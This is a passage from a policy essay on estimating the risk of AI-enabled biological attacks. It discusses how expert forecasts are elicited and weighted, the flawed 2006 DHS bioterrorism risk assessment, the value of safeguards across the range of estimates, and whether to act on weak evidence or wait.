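A compromise is to keep the probability but also report how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Your best estimate of the probability of rolling a star might be one in three, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. But you know of a star on only one of the six faces, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls one in six the "belief" and four in six the "plausibility". The gap between them represents what you don't know.

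He proposes dividing an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Very different opinions can then produce the same probability. Suppose two experts both put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent. One is 0.3 per cent certain that it will happen and 99.7 per cent certain that it won't. The other is 0.003 per cent certain that it will and 0.997 per cent certain that it won't, and treats the remaining 99 per cent as ignorance. Both experts have the same ratio between the two certainties, but only the first claims to have strong evidence that the risk is low.

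Lohn would have policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would take little effort, and the answers could show whether experts disagree about the evidence or about what to assume when there isn't any. However, the answers are also subjective, and a decision-maker who knows that the experts are 99 per cent ignorant still has to decide what to do.

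Lohn's approach could also use seed scores to set each expert's reliability instead of their relative weight. Performance weights always add up to one, so the experts share all the weight even if every one of them did badly. Lohn lets the analyst treat an expert as, say, 30 per cent reliable and assign the other 70 per cent to ignorance. A panel of poor judges would then produce a result that was mostly ignorance instead of a confident-looking average. Analysts would still need relevant seed questions and a rule for converting scores into reliabilities.

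### An earlier attempt with bioterrorism

The US government has already tried to guide biodefence with elicited probabilities. In 2006 it completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Dozens of experts on biological weapons estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as the choice of target, and computer models estimated the consequences. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support.

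Five members of the review committee summarised its conclusions in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The main objection was that the assessment used fixed probabilities, supplied by experts, for each of the terrorists' choices, as if terrorism were a natural hazard like an earthquake. A real attacker would look for weaknesses in the defences and choose accordingly.

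Parnell and colleagues also object that multiplying many small probabilities made every threat look insignificant, as it would have done for the attacks of September 11. This objection is less convincing, because any single detailed scenario is unlikely and an analyst can add the scenarios' probabilities together. But the point about attackers' choices is serious for AI. If one company's safeguards work, some attackers will switch to another model, and a forecast that ignores this will exaggerate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

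The committee unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk, partly because officials could not easily use it to compare responses. The committee proposed models that calculate which attack would best serve a terrorist's aims, given the defences. Experts would not have to guess what terrorists will choose, but the models require assumptions about what terrorists want. The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 edition would not have altered the committee's verdict on the method.

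Performance weighting would not have corrected most of these faults, which came from the model and the questions experts had to answer for it. Righetti avoids some of them by using only six factors and publishing a calculator in which readers can enter their own values. But the people in his model do not adapt their plans to particular defences, so the committee's main objection still partly applies.

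### How much the weights change

Parry and colleagues provide the closest thing to a performance-weighted estimate of biological risk from AI. The median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak was 0.3 per cent for their whole panel and 0.18 per cent for the 15 people who best predicted the results of a laboratory trial. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, these figures would mean 300 and 180 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths could be lower, because the definition also covers outbreaks that kill fewer people but cause $1 trillion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so its experts' median of 0.3 per cent implies at least 300 expected deaths a year.

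Selecting the most accurate forecasters changed the estimate by a factor of 1.7. The middle half of the panel's answers spanned a factor of 200, from 0.005 to 1 per cent, or 5 to 1,000 expected deaths. On a logarithmic scale, selection moved the estimate by about a tenth of that range. In the second survey, the two medians differed by a factor of two.

A proper set of seed questions might change the estimate more. In the Lake Erie study, performance weights more than tripled the median forecast for one species of carp. But the choice between the mean and the median of the forecasters' probabilities could matter at least as much, and expected deaths depend on the mean. The panel's median and quartiles imply a mean of at least about 0.33 per cent. If the highest quarter of the answers averaged 5 per cent, the mean would be at least 1.3 per cent.

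### Which decisions survive the disagreement

A decision-maker doesn't need to know the exact risk if the same choice is best across most of the range. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly risk of an epidemic. The table shows how much that reduction would be worth each year, using Righetti's value per life and two possible death tolls.

| Yearly risk | Source of the figure | Value if 100,000 die | Value if 2.5 million die |
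|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Lower quartile of the panel | $22 million | $550 million |
| 0.18% | Median of the 15 most accurate | $0.8 billion | $20 billion |
| 0.3% | Median of the panel | $1.3 billion | $33 billion |
| 1% | Upper quartile of the panel | $4.4 billion | $109 billion |

In every row of the table, a safeguard is worth having at $10 million a year but not at $200 billion. A quarter of the forecasters gave answers below 0.005 per cent, so some people might reject even the $10 million safeguard. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, the choice between the two medians would affect the decision only for safeguards costing between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion a year. Uncertainty about the death toll matters far more, since it changes every value 25-fold.

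The table's figures are based on the assumption that the safeguard works. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected a larger effect. They estimated that protected AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together cut the risk by about two thirds in one AI scenario. That figure is also elicited, and it may be too high if attackers can switch to unprotected models.

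Anterola and colleagues apply a similar check to their cyberattack estimates. They put the yearly harm from cybercrime without AI at $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, public access to the most capable models adds more harm than their reference level of $1 billion a year. Their conclusion about restricting access to vetted users is less certain, because it depends on how well the vetting works as well as on the baseline harm. The estimate can therefore support a conclusion about public access without settling which restrictions would be enough.

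Policymakers who borrowed a threshold from another industry would still have to choose between a limit on individual risk and a limit on societal risk. Spread over 8 billion people, 300 expected deaths a year is a risk of about 4 in 100 million for each person. That is far below the level at which the British nuclear industry calls the risk from a single plant broadly acceptable, and even a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths would be below it. But many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and an epidemic might well exceed such a limit. The choice of limit could therefore matter more than any choice of expert weights.

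### Acting now or waiting

Some measures protect against more than AI-enabled attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. Many thought governments and companies could already reduce the risk by combining safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders, better monitoring and preparation for outbreaks. Some described early detection and response as "no-regret" measures because they reduce the harm from many kinds of threat. Preparation for natural outbreaks would pass even Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

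Such measures can still fail. The US government's BioWatch programme, which monitors the air in cities for biological agents, has often raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes, undermining trust in the system. If each false alarm disrupts a city, even a measure that seems cheap may have high costs.

Restrictions on research are harder to justify with such uncertain figures. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report by the research organisation RAND that recommends nine kinds of measure, including controls on some biological data and tools. Much of this material is now freely available, and restricting it could slow the search for new medicines. The report's lead author suggests tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could still use the most sensitive data. The size of the risk matters much more in deciding whether tiered access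 is worth the delay and expense than in deciding whether to prepare for outbreaks.

Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 0.3 per cent chance of happening each year, and a safeguard would halve that chance, each year's delay adds 150 expected deaths. The figure is two or three deaths at the panel's lower quartile and 500 at its upper quartile. The evidence may also be out of date when it arrives. A participant in the 2025 meeting pointed out that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022.

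The case for waiting is strongest when a relevant result is due soon and the safeguard is expensive or hard to reverse. A company can relax its filters if a new trial finds little uplift, so it can reasonably introduce them on weak evidence. But once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify the model, users can copy them and remove the safeguards. Postponing publication deprives people of the model for a few months, whereas the company can't take back published weights if the risk turns out to be high.
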